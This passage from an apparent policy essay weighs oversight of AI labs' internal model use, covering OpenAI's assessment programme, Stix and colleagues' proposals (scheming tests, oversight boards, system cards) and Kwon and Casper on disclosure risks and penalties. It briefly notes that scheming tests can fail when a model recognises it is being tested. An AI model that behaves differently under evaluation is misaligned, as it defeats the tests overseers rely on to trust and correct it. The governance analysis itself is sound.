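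Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss problems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, and the published terms make that hard to dispute.

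Evaluators also have too much material to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that during the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access won't help much if nobody has time to read the logs. The agreements are also voluntary, so a company can offer less next time. A law could fix that by requiring access and having the unredacted findings sent to a regulator, but there would still be a shortage of qualified people.

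### The recommendations of Stix and colleagues

Stix and colleagues addressed their five recommendations to companies, and most would change a developer's practices more than they would improve a regulator's view of them. A developer would test for scheming before internal use and give each employee only the access their work requires. An oversight board and a dedicated team would supervise internal deployment, and the company would work with governments to plan for emergencies.

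These steps should reduce risk and would leave records that an investigator could demand. But the board would be part of the company whose decisions it reviews, and tests for scheming can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested.

Under their remaining proposal, the developer would write a system card describing a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards before staff start using it, and share the card with selected people, including relevant government agencies. In the EU calendar, the AI Office would then have test results in July instead of October. Staff would have to wait for the card before using the model, and the card would be out of date as soon as the weekly fine-tuning began. A short update after each reassessment would help keep it current.

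Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. This might persuade companies to take part, but it would also give governments a reason to be lenient with developers they had helped.

### The risks and costs of disclosure

Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets and that regulators can leak them. An office that collected test results from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. This is a good reason not to send weights or full evaluation data to an agency like Cal OES, which the legislature didn't set up to hold such material.

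The risk of leaks is a weaker argument against letting officials read the material on the developer's premises, where METR's staff already work on company computers. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have long inspected companies while keeping their information confidential. The government would have to pay for vetted experts, who are scarce and whom the developers also want to hire. Developers' own security is imperfect too. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages developers from spending enough on security for their internal models, because strong protection is expensive and slows them down.

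The burden on research depends mostly on what triggers a duty. If every fine-tuning run required a report, researchers would spend their time on paperwork and officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the trigger on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. Most small experiments would then stay exempt, but the regulator would have to trust the developer's description. A threshold for the total computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that summarises millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that runs for an hour.

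Each of these rules also needs a penalty that matters to the company. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the developer shows that it complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe their internal models. A ban on releases would matter to OpenAI or Anthropic but not to a laboratory that sells nothing, and a fine based on revenue would cost that laboratory nothing. Only personal liability would still work there, provided someone discovers the lie.
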